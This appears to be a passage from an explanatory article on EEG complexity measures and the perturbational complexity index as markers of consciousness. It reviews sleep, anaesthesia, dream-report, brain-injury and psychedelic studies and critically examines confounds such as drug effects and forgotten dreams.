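Researchers divide the EEG into windows of a few seconds. Within each window they calculate the signal's amplitude at every moment, meaning the size of the swing whether the wave is at a peak or a trough. They find the median amplitude and replace every value above it with 1 and every other value with 0. A program then counts patterns in the resulting string.

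The program reads from left to right and keeps lengthening the current piece for as long as the same run of digits also began at some earlier point in the string. When the piece becomes something new, the program cuts there and starts the next piece. Take the string 0001101001000101. The first 0 is new, so it forms a piece by itself. The next piece starts with 0, which has occurred before, and grows to 00, which also began earlier, at the first digit. It then grows to 001, which is new, so the program cuts again. The whole string splits like this:

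0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

That makes six pieces. The last one, 101, had occurred before, but the string ends there and the program counts whatever remains. The string 0101010101010101 has the same length but gives only three:

0 · 1 · 01010101010101

After the first two digits, everything repeats what came before, so the program never finds a place to cut.

Longer strings contain more pieces whatever their structure, so researchers divide the number of pieces by the number in a randomly shuffled copy. Shuffling the second string might produce 0110100010111001, which splits into seven pieces. The score would then be 3 divided by 7, or 0.43. With such short strings the result depends heavily on the shuffle, but real recordings are much longer. Schartner and colleagues used ten-second windows from 25 electrodes, with 250 values per second from each, for a total of 62,500 digits. Repeating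 the shuffle 50 times changed the result by less than 0.002%.

Laboratories differ on some of the steps. Schartner and colleagues split the amplitude at its mean instead of its median, and their program builds a dictionary of patterns, so it would count the short examples above slightly differently. They tried several versions of the count and got nearly identical results. They also listed the digits from all 25 electrodes at one moment, followed by all 25 at the next, so their score reflects variety across the scalp as well as over time. Other laboratories score each electrode separately and take the average.

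A completely random string has the highest Lempel–Ziv complexity, so a high score does not show that brain activity is organised. Twenty-five unconnected noise generators would score close to 1. According to the theories that inspired the measure, conscious experience is both varied and unified, and the brain activity behind it must be too. Schartner and colleagues acknowledge that Lempel–Ziv complexity of ongoing EEG captures only the variety.

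### Propofol and sleep

Schartner and colleagues measured complexity in seven volunteers during wakeful rest, mild sedation, unresponsiveness and recovery. It fell clearly under general anaesthesia. But they defined loss of consciousness as not responding to commands, so the fall shows only that complexity changes with the drug and with responsiveness.

In a rat study, *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, propofol and the gas sevoflurane reduced the variety of the EEG and ketamine made no detectable difference, much as in people. Psychedelic drugs such as LSD raise that variety above its normal waking level.

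Complexity also varies with sleep stage. In *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*, Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023) recorded 27 people and calculated the score for about 6,000 half-minute stretches of waking and sleep.

| State | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Awake | 0.541 |
| N1 | 0.544 |
| N2 | 0.496 |
| N3 | 0.451 |
| REM | 0.532 |

The REM figure comes from only 46 stretches, but *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* reports that many studies, using several measures of complexity, also found REM sleep closer to waking than to deep sleep. However, in recordings from inside the skull, one part of the temporal lobe showed no difference between waking and any stage of sleep.

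On average, complexity is high in the stages in which people often report vivid experiences and low in those in which they report fewer. But the stages differ in many other ways. Deep sleep is full of slow waves, and a large, regular wave produces a repetitive string of digits. Aamodt and colleagues compared complexity with a simpler property of the EEG, how steeply its power declines from slow to fast frequencies. The two were correlated and gave broadly the same results across sleep. A measure that responded only to slow waves could produce much the same table.

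### Two sleepers in the same stage

A fairer test compares people in the same sleep stage, as Siclari and colleagues did. If complexity tracks experience, people who are dreaming in N2 should score higher than those who are not. The Oslo laboratory where Aamodt works tested this twice.

For *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience* (2021), volunteers stayed awake all night, and researchers woke them repeatedly from sleep in the laboratory the next morning. In the 2023 study, volunteers got up three hours early and slept in the laboratory that evening. In both studies, the researchers analysed the last 30 seconds before each alarm.

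| Report on waking from N2 | 2021: awakenings | 2021: complexity | 2023: awakenings | 2023: complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with content | 41 | 0.953 | 73 | 0.467 |
| White dream | 9 | 0.960 | 16 | 0.468 |
| No experience | 9 | 0.956 | 10 | 0.461 |

The 2021 and 2023 figures are not comparable, because the 2021 study combined 12 electrodes into one string and the 2023 study averaged single electrodes over the back of the head. Neither study found a reliable difference between the three kinds of report. In 2021, the sleepers who described dreams had the lowest average. In 2023, the researchers also looked at each electrode separately and found no place on the scalp where complexity distinguished dreams from dreamless sleep. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, got the same negative result with propofol.

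The sleep studies collected so few reports of no experience that they could have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the 2023 figures suggests that dreaming could raise complexity by about 0.02, almost half the gap between N2 and N3, without the researchers noticing. Some of the ten "no experience" answers may also have come from people who had forgotten a dream. Still, an effect that size would overlap too much with ordinary variation to show whether a particular sleeper was dreaming.

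In the 2021 study, complexity over the back of the head was higher in dreams that consisted more of sights and sounds and less of thoughts. In 2023 the researchers replaced the single scale from thoughts to perceptions with separate ratings of how perceptual, vivid and varied each dream was, and none of the ratings was related to complexity. The results were largely the same when they recalculated the scores by the 2021 method. The 2021 finding had only just passed the researchers' strict statistical threshold, so it was probably a fluke.

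Siclari and colleagues found less slow activity at the back of the brain before dream reports, so one would expect complexity there to rise. The Oslo studies may have had too few dreamless awakenings to detect this rise, or the hot-zone effect may be weaker than it first appeared, as the low scores of the classifiers in the DREAM database suggest.

### Cut off or unconscious

Casey and colleagues (2022) looked for separate signs of being disconnected and being unconscious. They recorded people's brain activity with 256 electrodes, woke them repeatedly and analysed the last 20 seconds before each awakening. They compared people who had been aware of the room with people who had been dreaming, and dreamers with people who reported no experience.

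Aamodt and colleagues trained computer classifiers to make both distinctions in people sedated with dexmedetomidine. The classifiers also worked on people sedated with propofol and on people who were naturally asleep. Drugs change the EEG in ways unrelated to experience, so a classifier that had learnt only the effects of dexmedetomidine would have failed on sleepers who had taken no drug.

The amount of delta activity at the very back of the head, a simple marker, did not carry over in the same way. The sign of disconnection was clearer. Sikka and colleagues report that dreamers showed more slow activity than people who were aware of the room, under both dexmedetomidine and propofol. Large slow waves can therefore accompany a dream, and a doctor who takes them as proof of unconsciousness may miss that a patient is conscious but disconnected from their surroundings.

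The classifier for unconsciousness may still partly have learnt to recognise people who would forget a dream. The fact that it also works on another drug does not rule this out, because people also forget under propofol and after sleep.

### Slow waves in children who are awake

Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that causes severe learning disability and usually prevents speech, have large slow waves in their EEG all day. In *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity*, Frohlich, Bird and colleagues (2020) point out that these recordings resemble those of unconscious people, although the children are awake and act deliberately. The children cannot describe their experiences, but few people who watched one of them play would doubt that the child was conscious.

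Siclari and colleagues think that the silent spells in slow waves disrupt experience. Either enough cortical cells keep working in these children, or the silent spells disrupt experience less than Siclari and colleagues think. The EEG alone does not show which is true.

Frohlich and colleagues then measured the complexity of the EEG in 35 of these children. It was higher when they were awake than when they were asleep. The difference remained when the researchers compared the most abnormal stretches of waking EEG with the stretches of sleep in which experience was least likely, and when they adjusted for the amount of delta activity. For these children, complexity was a better guide than slow waves. The result also shows that complexity is not just an indirect measure of slow waves, at least when slow waves have an unusual cause. But the comparison was again between waking and sleep, so the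 difference could reflect wakefulness as easily as experience.

*Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* found that brain activity in anaesthetised rats can become more complex without the animals waking. The rats breathed the anaesthetic sevoflurane throughout, while researchers delivered a drug that mimics the brain chemical acetylcholine to parts of the cortex. The drug woke the rats when it was delivered to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but not when it was delivered to the parietal cortex. Slow waves weakened and complexity rose about as much in the rats that stayed unconscious as in those that woke.

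A monitor that relied on complexity would have classified both groups as awake. The sleeping rats might conceivably have been dreaming, in which case the score correctly indicated awareness, but rats can't report whether they dreamed.

### Cascades

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) looks at bursts of activity that spread from one part of the brain to others. It begins with a simulation of 84 connected brain regions. The regions flickered on and off independently when the connections were weak and locked into one fixed pattern when they were strong. At a setting in between, activity spread in cascades of many sizes and durations, and the simulated brain kept switching between patterns. At about this setting, a simulated magnetic pulse also produced its most complex response, up to five times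 as complex as the activity without it.

They then looked for the same properties in real EEG recordings from 15 volunteers, each recorded awake and under one drug. Five received propofol, five xenon and five ketamine. To find cascades, they marked each electrode as active whenever its signal was more than three standard deviations from its average. A cascade began when one electrode became active and ended when all were quiet again. The researchers listed which electrodes took part in each cascade and counted the different combinations, which they call the functional repertoire.

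The repertoire was larger in waking than under anaesthesia in all 15 people. Lempel–Ziv complexity distinguished the two states less reliably on the same recordings. It separated them in all five people on propofol, but its values for the two states overlapped in two of the five on xenon, and in two of the five on ketamine it was higher under the drug than in waking.

However, all of the ketamine volunteers described dreams when they came round, and none of the propofol or xenon volunteers reported any experience. A measure of experience should have grouped the ketamine recordings with the waking ones. The repertoire instead grouped nearly all of them with the propofol and xenon recordings, so it appears to track anaesthesia or the loss of contact with the surroundings.

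Another of their measures, fluidity, grouped the recordings differently. Researchers calculate which electrodes are in step with one another in each short stretch of the recording, then measure how much that pattern varies over time. Fluidity was high in every recording made in waking or under ketamine, and low in every recording made under propofol or xenon. On these recordings it matched a score from magnetic stimulation, which is harder to obtain because it needs a stimulator and hundreds of pulses.

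The perfect result comes from 30 recordings, and the researchers had no separate group on which to test the threshold. The result may also reflect a difference between drugs rather than a difference in experience. Everyone who reported no experience had received propofol or xenon, so any measure of what those two drugs have in common, and ketamine lacks, would sort the recordings equally well. In other experiments, most volunteers whom researchers managed to wake during a propofol infusion described dreams. To find out whether fluidity tracks experience, researchers would have to wake people repeatedly on one drug and compare fluidity just before reports of dreams with fluidity just before reports of no experience.

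## Stimulating the brain and scoring its response

An ordinary EEG shows how active the brain is, but it is a poor guide to which areas influence one another, because activity in two areas may rise and fall together when one drives the other or when a third drives both. Researchers can test for influence by triggering activity in one place and seeing where it goes. They hold a magnetic coil against the scalp, send a brief pulse into the cortex and record the response with EEG. The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, turns that response into a single number. In a comparison of 150 people, PCI separated the conscious from the unconscious without an error. It is much less certain whether PCI can tell who is dreaming among people in the same state.

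### A whole with many parts

PCI is based on two features of experience. Every experience is one of an enormous number that a person could have had, which researchers call differentiation. Every experience is also a whole, which they call integration. For example, someone looking at a red door sees its colour and shape together and cannot split the experience into two independent ones.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who helped invent PCI, based integrated information theory on observations like these. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts generate more information by interacting than they do separately. The symbol for this additional information is Φ (phi).

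Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced PCI in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). They note that earlier indices of this kind worked only for simple simulated systems or under very restrictive assumptions, so they looked for something they could measure in a human brain. They reasoned that if a person is conscious, a pulse to one spot should affect many distant areas, and those areas should respond in different ways. If the person is unconscious, the response should either stay near the coil or spread everywhere in the same form.

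PCI is only loosely tied to integrated information theory. Bajwa and colleagues describe such measures as rough stand-ins for Φ and suggest that they may be too coarse to capture what matters for consciousness. If PCI works, that supports a link between consciousness and complex interaction in the brain, which other theories also accept, and defenders of integrated information theory can attribute any failure to PCI being only an approximation of Φ.

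### From pulse to number

Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, describe how the pulse works. A current of about 5,000 amperes runs through the coil for a few hundred microseconds. This produces a changing magnetic field that passes through the skull and creates an electric field in the cortex, which makes cells there fire. The usual figure-of-eight coil concentrates the effect in roughly ten square centimetres near the surface. Researchers use a scan of the person's brain to aim the coil and keep it in place. They also play noise through earplugs to mask the coil's click, which would produce its own brain response.

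The response to one pulse is hard to see among the brain's other activity. Researchers repeat the pulse about every two seconds, usually 150 to 300 times, and average the recordings so that activity unrelated to the pulse tends to cancel out.

They then estimate where in the cortex the averaged response came from. Many different patterns of current could produce the same voltages on the scalp, so they use a fixed rule to choose one. This gives an estimated current for thousands of places in the cortex at each moment of the first 300 milliseconds.

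A statistical test compares each of these currents with the activity before the pulse. The program writes a 1 if the current is clearly larger than expected by chance, and a 0 otherwise. The result is a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment.

The Lempel–Ziv count from the previous section gives the number of distinct patterns in the grid. A grid with more 1s can hold more patterns, so the researchers correct for this:

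PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of cells in the grid and p is the share of cells containing a 1. The correction amounts to dividing c by the number of patterns expected if the same number of 1s were scattered at random. Suppose a grid has 3,000 places and 100 moments, so L is 300,000, and a tenth of the cells contain a 1. H is then 0.469, and a random grid would have about 7,700 patterns. If the program finds 4,000 patterns, the PCI is 0.52. If it finds 1,800, the PCI is 0.23.

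Casali's team showed in one volunteer why the spread of a response is not enough to measure consciousness. The volunteer scored 0.51 while awake. In non-REM sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief response that stayed near the coil. A much stronger pulse set off a large slow wave across the cortex, but many areas simply became active together for a few hundred milliseconds. Both sleep responses scored a little over 0.2, although a measure of spread alone would have given the strong pulse a high score.

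Averaging also deals with a weakness of Lempel–Ziv complexity in ongoing EEG, where unconnected noise generators score close to 1. These generators would not respond to the pulse, so the grid would be almost empty. Researchers set PCI to 0 when no more than about 1% of the cells are significant, because chance alone would produce that many.

### A faster version

Estimating the sources requires a dense net of electrodes and about five minutes of computing per recording. Researchers later devised PCI-ST (for "state transitions"), which skips this step and takes less than a second.

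Neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same signal, so the program first reduces the averaged traces to a few independent ones, known as principal components. For each component, it compares the voltage at every moment with the voltage at every other moment and counts how often the signal moves between clearly different levels. It then subtracts a similar count for the period before the pulse. The program sets the threshold for a clear difference at the value that makes the response stand out most from the earlier activity. PCI-ST is the sum of these results across all components.

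In tests on 108 healthy people, waking responses had on average about 7 components with 6.7 extra transitions each, and the average PCI-ST was 48. In non-REM sleep or under propofol, midazolam or xenon, responses had about 4 components with 3.5 extra transitions each, and the average PCI-ST was 14. The original index, PCI, separated the waking recordings from the others with an AUC of 0.995, and PCI-ST did so with an AUC of 0.998. PCI-ST worked almost as well with 19 electrodes as with 60. The two indices use different scales, so a PCI-ST of 22 does not correspond to a PCI of 0.22.

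### The first 52 people

Casali's team calculated PCI for 208 recordings from 52 people. Patients in a minimally conscious state show definite but inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following something with their eyes.

| Group | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
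| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

Healthy people who slept or took a drug appear in more than one row because the researchers also tested them awake. Among healthy people, scores from full wakefulness did not overlap with scores from deep sleep or anaesthesia. In awake people, neither the position of the coil nor the strength of the pulse significantly affected the score, as long as the pulse produced a clear response. The scores of awake people diverged from the others about a tenth of a second after the pulse.

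Casali's team counted volunteers given the drugs as unconscious when they no longer reacted to mild prodding or shaking, and sleepers as unconscious after more than five minutes of N3. The team called consciousness in these conditions "unambiguously lost", but in the awakening studies that Stucky compared, people described some content after about half of the awakenings from N3. Casali's team also stimulated one sleeper's brain during REM sleep, and that person scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. A test with dreams on both sides of the comparison would have needed many more such reports.

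### Dreams after ketamine

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, added reports from people who had been under anaesthetic drugs. They gave each drug to six healthy volunteers until they no longer reacted to anything, a Ramsay score of 6. They recorded the brain's response to magnetic pulses before and during the anaesthetic, then questioned the volunteers a few minutes after they began responding again.

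| Drug | PCI awake | PCI under the drug | Reported dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | 6 of 6 |

The first two score columns give averages, with the range in brackets. Under propofol, the response stayed near the coil and quickly faded. Under xenon, a large uniform wave spread across the cortex. Under ketamine, activity moved between distant areas much as it does when people are awake.

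All three groups were equally unresponsive, so PCI was not simply measuring responsiveness. The ketamine volunteers described long, vivid dreams unrelated to the laboratory, and confirmed their accounts an hour later. Four of them also saw distortions of the room as they came round, but could tell these apart from the earlier dreams. They are therefore unlikely to have invented everything on waking.

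Reports of no experience are less reliable. One xenon volunteer had the impression of feeling something just before waking but could not recall what, which sleep researchers would probably class as a white dream. Sarasso and colleagues summarise the propofol and xenon volunteers as having had "no conscious experience and/or no recall", which combines two possibilities that a test of consciousness has to separate. They argue that forgetting is unlikely because the volunteers had healthy memories, received only one drug and answered questions within minutes. But people under propofol can lose or change their accounts within minutes.

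The drugs also affect cells differently. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that propofol, by strengthening inhibition, and xenon, by acting on potassium channels, make cortical cells fall silent soon after the pulse excites them, which stops the activity from passing between areas. Ketamine has neither effect. The same explanation may apply to brain injury. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) links low complexity in unresponsive patients to silent periods like those of sleep. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) reports that rats with electrodes inside the skull had a complex response when awake and a far simpler one under propofol and the gas sevoflurane.

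The mechanism explains why PCI falls, but it does not show whether people stop having experiences when it does. As with fluidity in ongoing EEG, the result may reflect a difference between the drugs rather than a difference in experience.

### The benchmark

The 100% figure comes from Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They wanted to set the index's threshold using people who could report whether they had been conscious, then apply it to patients who could not report anything. Their benchmark group was 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate.

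The benchmark's conscious group included awake people, with and without brain injuries, and people who were unresponsive while dreaming or under ketamine but later described vivid experiences. The unconscious group consisted of people who were unresponsive in non-REM sleep or under midazolam, xenon or propofol and reported no experience on waking.

Neither description fits someone who dreamt under propofol, midazolam or xenon, a sleeper who woke with a white dream, or a volunteer who was too groggy to answer. Patients who could not communicate were left for the second stage.

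A PCI of 0.31 separated the two sides perfectly. But Casarotto and colleagues chose this threshold from the scores of the same 150 people, so it might produce some errors in a new group. The benchmark also left out people who had experiences in a state where others had none, who would have been the most informative. So a measure that only distinguished waking, REM sleep and ketamine from deep sleep and the other three drugs would also have been right every time.

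Researchers then tested 81 patients who could not communicate. PCI was above the threshold in 36 of the 38 patients in a minimally conscious state (94.7%). Of the 43 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, 9 had high scores, 21 had low scores and 13 showed no measurable response. The 9 with high scores were more likely to recover consciousness later.

The 94.7% is a stronger result than the perfect score in the benchmark, because the researchers had fixed the threshold beforehand and the patients' behaviour was independent evidence that they were conscious. The nine high scores are harder to interpret, because they could come from conscious patients who can't show it or from brains that can produce a complex response without any experience. Later recovery favours the first explanation but does not establish that the patients were conscious when tested.

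### High scores behind an abnormal EEG

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test with the same threshold on 24 patients in Moscow. The people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. PCI was high in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, in the one patient who had recovered beyond that state, and in 4 of 11 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

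A neurophysiologist who also did not know the diagnoses rated the patients' ordinary EEGs. Two minimally conscious patients had high PCI scores despite severely abnormal EEGs. Among the four unresponsive patients with high scores, the EEG was mildly abnormal in one, moderately abnormal in another and severely abnormal in a third. The fourth patient's recording was not good enough to rate.

*Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index* found the same mismatch in 40 minimally conscious patients. Some had EEGs dominated by delta waves, with greatly reduced alpha activity, a pattern doctors associate with unresponsive wakefulness. All 40 had PCI scores in the conscious range, so slow waves were a poor guide to consciousness, as in the children with Angelman syndrome.

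Follow-up of the Moscow patients was limited. Six months later, the researchers had information on three of the four unresponsive patients with high scores. One had progressed to a minimally conscious state, and the other two had not improved. Those two may have been conscious but unable to show it, they may have recovered later, or their scores may have been misleading.

A low score can also have several causes. Ziemann and colleagues warn that a severely damaged area may not respond to the pulse at all, so doctors have to find healthy tissue to stimulate. Researchers usually try several places and keep the highest score. In Moscow, each session took about three hours, and half of the patients were stimulated at only one place, partly because they grew tired or restless. Sinitsyn and colleagues accept that some of their scores may be too low.

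### Dreamers and non-dreamers in the same sleep

The review *Consciousness and complexity* reports that studies of many conditions all found higher complexity when consciousness was present than when it was lost. Most of those studies compared different states, such as waking and anaesthesia. In two experiments with magnetic pulses, researchers instead asked people about their experiences within a single state.

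Jaakko Nieminen and colleagues studied non-REM sleep in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* (2016). They stimulated the brains of six sleepers, woke them up to 16 times a night and asked what they had been experiencing. They questioned the sleepers 244 times after non-REM sleep and discarded 21 attempts because the person was too confused to answer.

When people reported no experience, the pulses just before waking had produced a larger negative wave than when they reported a dream, and the brain's response had kept in step with the pulses for a shorter time. The larger the wave, the fewer words people used to describe their dreams. Recordings from inside the skull link this wave to cells falling silent, the mechanism that Sarasso and colleagues propose for propofol and xenon.

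This is some of the best evidence that the response to a pulse reflects experience and not just sleep stage. But it comes from only six people, and the size of a wave is a simpler measurement than PCI. The reports also can't rule out forgotten dreams, and perhaps sleepers with larger waves were less able to remember theirs.

Nieminen and colleagues found no difference when they analysed a similar number of pulses from longer before the awakening. If experiences come and go within minutes, a measurement has to be taken close to the report to match it. PCI needs more than 100 pulses, which take at least three or four minutes, so its score would mix a short dream with whatever came before it.

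### Dreamers under propofol

Bajwa and colleagues tried a similar experiment with propofol in Oslo. They raised the dose gradually in 20 volunteers until only a loud call and a firm pinch of the shoulder muscle would rouse them. They gave up to 300 pulses, recorded a minute of ordinary EEG, and then woke the volunteer with the drug still flowing. They repeated this up to three times. Each time a volunteer woke, they asked "What did you experience?" and then "Did you experience anything?"

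Of the 52 awakenings, 24 produced reports of experience and 5 produced reports of no experience. The other 23 were uninterpretable because the volunteer didn't wake, didn't answer or couldn't be understood. Twelve of the reports of experience were vivid accounts with scenes or stories, including one about belonging to a wolf pack. Reports of experience made up 82% of the 29 interpretable answers. If all 23 uninterpretable awakenings had followed periods without experience, the figure would be 46%.

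To reduce false reports, the researchers told volunteers beforehand that an answer of "nothing" was just as interesting as a dream. After the questions about experience, they asked volunteers to repeat five words and to name the countries of real and invented cities. The volunteers could repeat the words and rarely made up countries for the invented cities. These results make it less likely that propofol had simply made people talkative, but they don't rule out dreams that began as the researcher called the volunteer's name.

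PCI-ST averaged 54 in waking and 22 under propofol. During sedation, it did not distinguish reports of experience from reports of no experience. Its estimated average was 21.7 for reports of experience, 21.7 for uninformative awakenings and 27.3 for reports of no experience. The higher score for reports of no experience is the opposite of what one would expect, but the differences were well within chance.

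With only five reports of no experience, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The pulses also covered about ten minutes and ended a minute before the awakening, so the score may describe a different period from the dream. Volunteers moved during awakenings and shifted the electrode caps, and the researchers had to hold the coil by hand. Bajwa and colleagues tried to repeat Nieminen's analysis on their own recordings but could not reasonably do so, because they had stimulated different places in different volunteers and had no pulses from the last minute before the awakening.

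The people who described dreams had low scores, and the small number of "no experience" reports does not affect that finding. A defender of PCI has to argue that these people were not dreaming during the ten minutes of pulses, that their reports were false, or that a score of 22 is not really low.

The last of these has some support. In the 108 healthy people used to test PCI-ST, the average score was 14 in the unconscious conditions, with a standard deviation of about 5, and 48 in waking, with a standard deviation of about 13. The Oslo volunteers' 22 is about one and a half standard deviations above the unconscious average and two below the waking average, where the two groups meet. But the laboratories used different equipment, so the scores may not be exactly comparable. Bajwa and colleagues themselves think their volunteers' scores largely overlapped with those typical of unconsciousness,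 and conclude that researchers should stop using low complexity as grounds for calling a state unconscious.

### Was anyone unconscious on propofol?

In Sarasso and colleagues' study, none of the six volunteers given propofol reported dreams, while Bajwa and colleagues' volunteers reported experiences in most interpretable awakenings. Reports in other experiments fell between these extremes.

| Study | How deep the propofol sedation was | When volunteers were questioned | Reports of experience |
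|---|---|---|---|
| Sarasso and colleagues | No reaction to stimulation | A few minutes after responding again | 0 of 6 volunteers |
| *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* | Unresponsive | Just after the infusion ended | 4 of 11 volunteers |
| Bajwa and colleagues | Woke to a loud call and a pinch | At once, with the drug still flowing | 24 of 29 interpretable awakenings |

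Chance might explain the gap between the first two studies, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between the first and the last. If 36% of people report dreams after propofol, as in *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, the probability that six people in a row report none is 0.64⁶, or about 7%. Radek and colleagues obtained reports of experience in 74% of interviews after propofol, and at that rate the probability of six interviews in a row without one would be about 0.03%.

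Depth of sedation is a plausible explanation. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, which reanalyses earlier recordings, gives the starting target for propofol as 3 micrograms per millilitre of blood plasma. In Oslo, the estimated concentration at the site where the drug acts had a median of 2.0 and a maximum of 3. Casali's team had already found that PCI falls as sedation deepens. Their six lightly sedated volunteers, who reacted to a loud call or a mild prod, all scored above 0.31, and fell below it when the dose rose. On this view, the Oslo volunteers were sedated lightly enough to dream, while those who received more propofol in the earlier study really had no experiences.

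Radek's experiment counts against this, because volunteers reported experiences about as often after the highest dose as when woken at a lower dose. Some may have dreamt while the drug was wearing off, but Sarasso's volunteers could have too, and none of them reported a dream.

The other obvious difference is when the volunteers were questioned. Sarasso's researchers waited until volunteers had recovered enough to respond, then waited another few minutes before questioning them, while the Oslo volunteers answered at once. Volunteers could have forgotten many dreams in that interval and so reported none. The studies that waited longest also used deeper sedation, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment would have to vary either the dose or the delay while holding the other constant.

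If some of the propofol volunteers labelled unconscious were in fact conscious, PCI's sensitivity would be lower than it appeared, but its specificity would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark had 90 conscious people, who all scored high, and 60 labelled unconscious, who all scored low. If 20 of the 60 had dreamt and forgotten, PCI would have missed 20 of 110 conscious people, giving a sensitivity of 82%. It would still have classified the other 40 correctly, so its specificity would stay at 100%.

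Mistakes of this kind would therefore make a low score weaker evidence that consciousness is absent, though a high score would still be good evidence that it is present. Nine of the 43 unresponsive patients whom Casarotto and colleagues tested had high scores, which give doctors a reason to suspect hidden consciousness. The other 34 scores are weaker grounds for ruling it out.

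## Psychedelics and the idea of being more conscious than normal

When a brain score falls under an anaesthetic, researchers can't easily tell whether the drop reflects a loss of experience, responsiveness or memory. Psychedelic drugs such as LSD, psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms) and DMT alter experience dramatically but leave people awake and usually able to describe it. Ketamine has a similar effect at doses well below those used for surgery.

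A person on LSD is clearly conscious, so a test that only detects consciousness should give the same result as in ordinary waking. A score that grades consciousness might change, and in several experiments with psychedelics, Lempel–Ziv complexity rose above its waking level. This could mean that people on these drugs are more conscious than normal. Alternatively, the score may follow consciousness only up to the waking level, just as body temperature is a fair guide to recovery from severe cold, but a person at 40 °C is not healthier than one at 37 °C. The drugs may also change the signal in a way that has little to do with consciousness.

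### Scores above waking

Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, reanalysed magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from three experiments, each of which compared one drug with a placebo. MEG detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The participants rested with their eyes open.

The drugs weaken alpha waves, and that alone can raise the complexity score because regular, repeating waves lower it. The researchers therefore made scrambled copies of each recording, which kept the strength of every frequency but randomised the timing of the waves. They divided each recording's score by the score of its copies to see whether any increase remained.

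| Drug | People | Scored higher than on placebo | Had a large rise | Scored higher after the frequency correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 14 | 86% | 57% | 86% |
| Low-dose ketamine | 19 | 89% | 74% | 100% |
| LSD | 15 | 100% | 93% | 93% |

These figures are for complexity over time at single places in the brain, the measure that rose most consistently. A large rise is more than 0.7 standard deviations, relative to the variation within a person's own recording. After the correction, nobody had a large rise. The increases for LSD and ketamine were statistically reliable with and without the correction. The increase for psilocybin was not reliable on any measure of diversity, although the researchers describe the effect as reliable for all three drugs.

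Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of the DMT experience assessed with multivariate EEG*, injected DMT into 13 volunteers, who lay with their eyes closed. The experience peaked two to three minutes after the injection and faded within about 20. EEG complexity rose in the 12 people whose recordings were usable. At the electrode with the clearest effect, out of about 30, the average rise was about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the individual rises, or 1.2 times after the frequency correction. Choosing the best electrode inflates both figures.

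### Do the scores follow the experience?

If complexity measures how much people are experiencing, it should rise most in those who report the strongest effects. Schartner and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "My imagination was extremely vivid" and "My thinking was muddled". For psilocybin and ketamine, people with higher average ratings tended to have larger rises in complexity, with correlations above 0.5. For LSD, the only correlation that strong was with a single rating of intensity given in the scanner, and that rating did not correlate as strongly for the other two drugs.

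The researchers call these results exploratory. They examined almost 50 correlations for each drug, and with 15 people, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about once in 17 tries. No single question correlated consistently with complexity across the three drugs. The LSD participants rated the peak of their experience, which came about two hours before the recording, and this might explain their weaker results.

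Timmermann and colleagues avoided that delay by asking participants for an intensity rating every minute. Complexity rose and fell with the ratings, even after the frequency correction. But both also followed the amount of DMT in the blood, so any drug effect with the same timing would have correlated with intensity, whether or not it was related to experience.

A later analysis suggests that correlations over time can depend heavily on which minutes researchers include. *Network control energy reductions under DMT* compared an fMRI measure of brain activity with EEG complexity and with intensity ratings. Over the whole recording, the correlations were −0.35 with complexity and −0.42 with intensity. In the 20 minutes after the dose, the correlation with complexity weakened to −0.11 and the correlation with intensity was no longer significant. The researchers think the once-a-minute ratings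 may have been too coarse for the shorter period.

### The brain's response to a pulse

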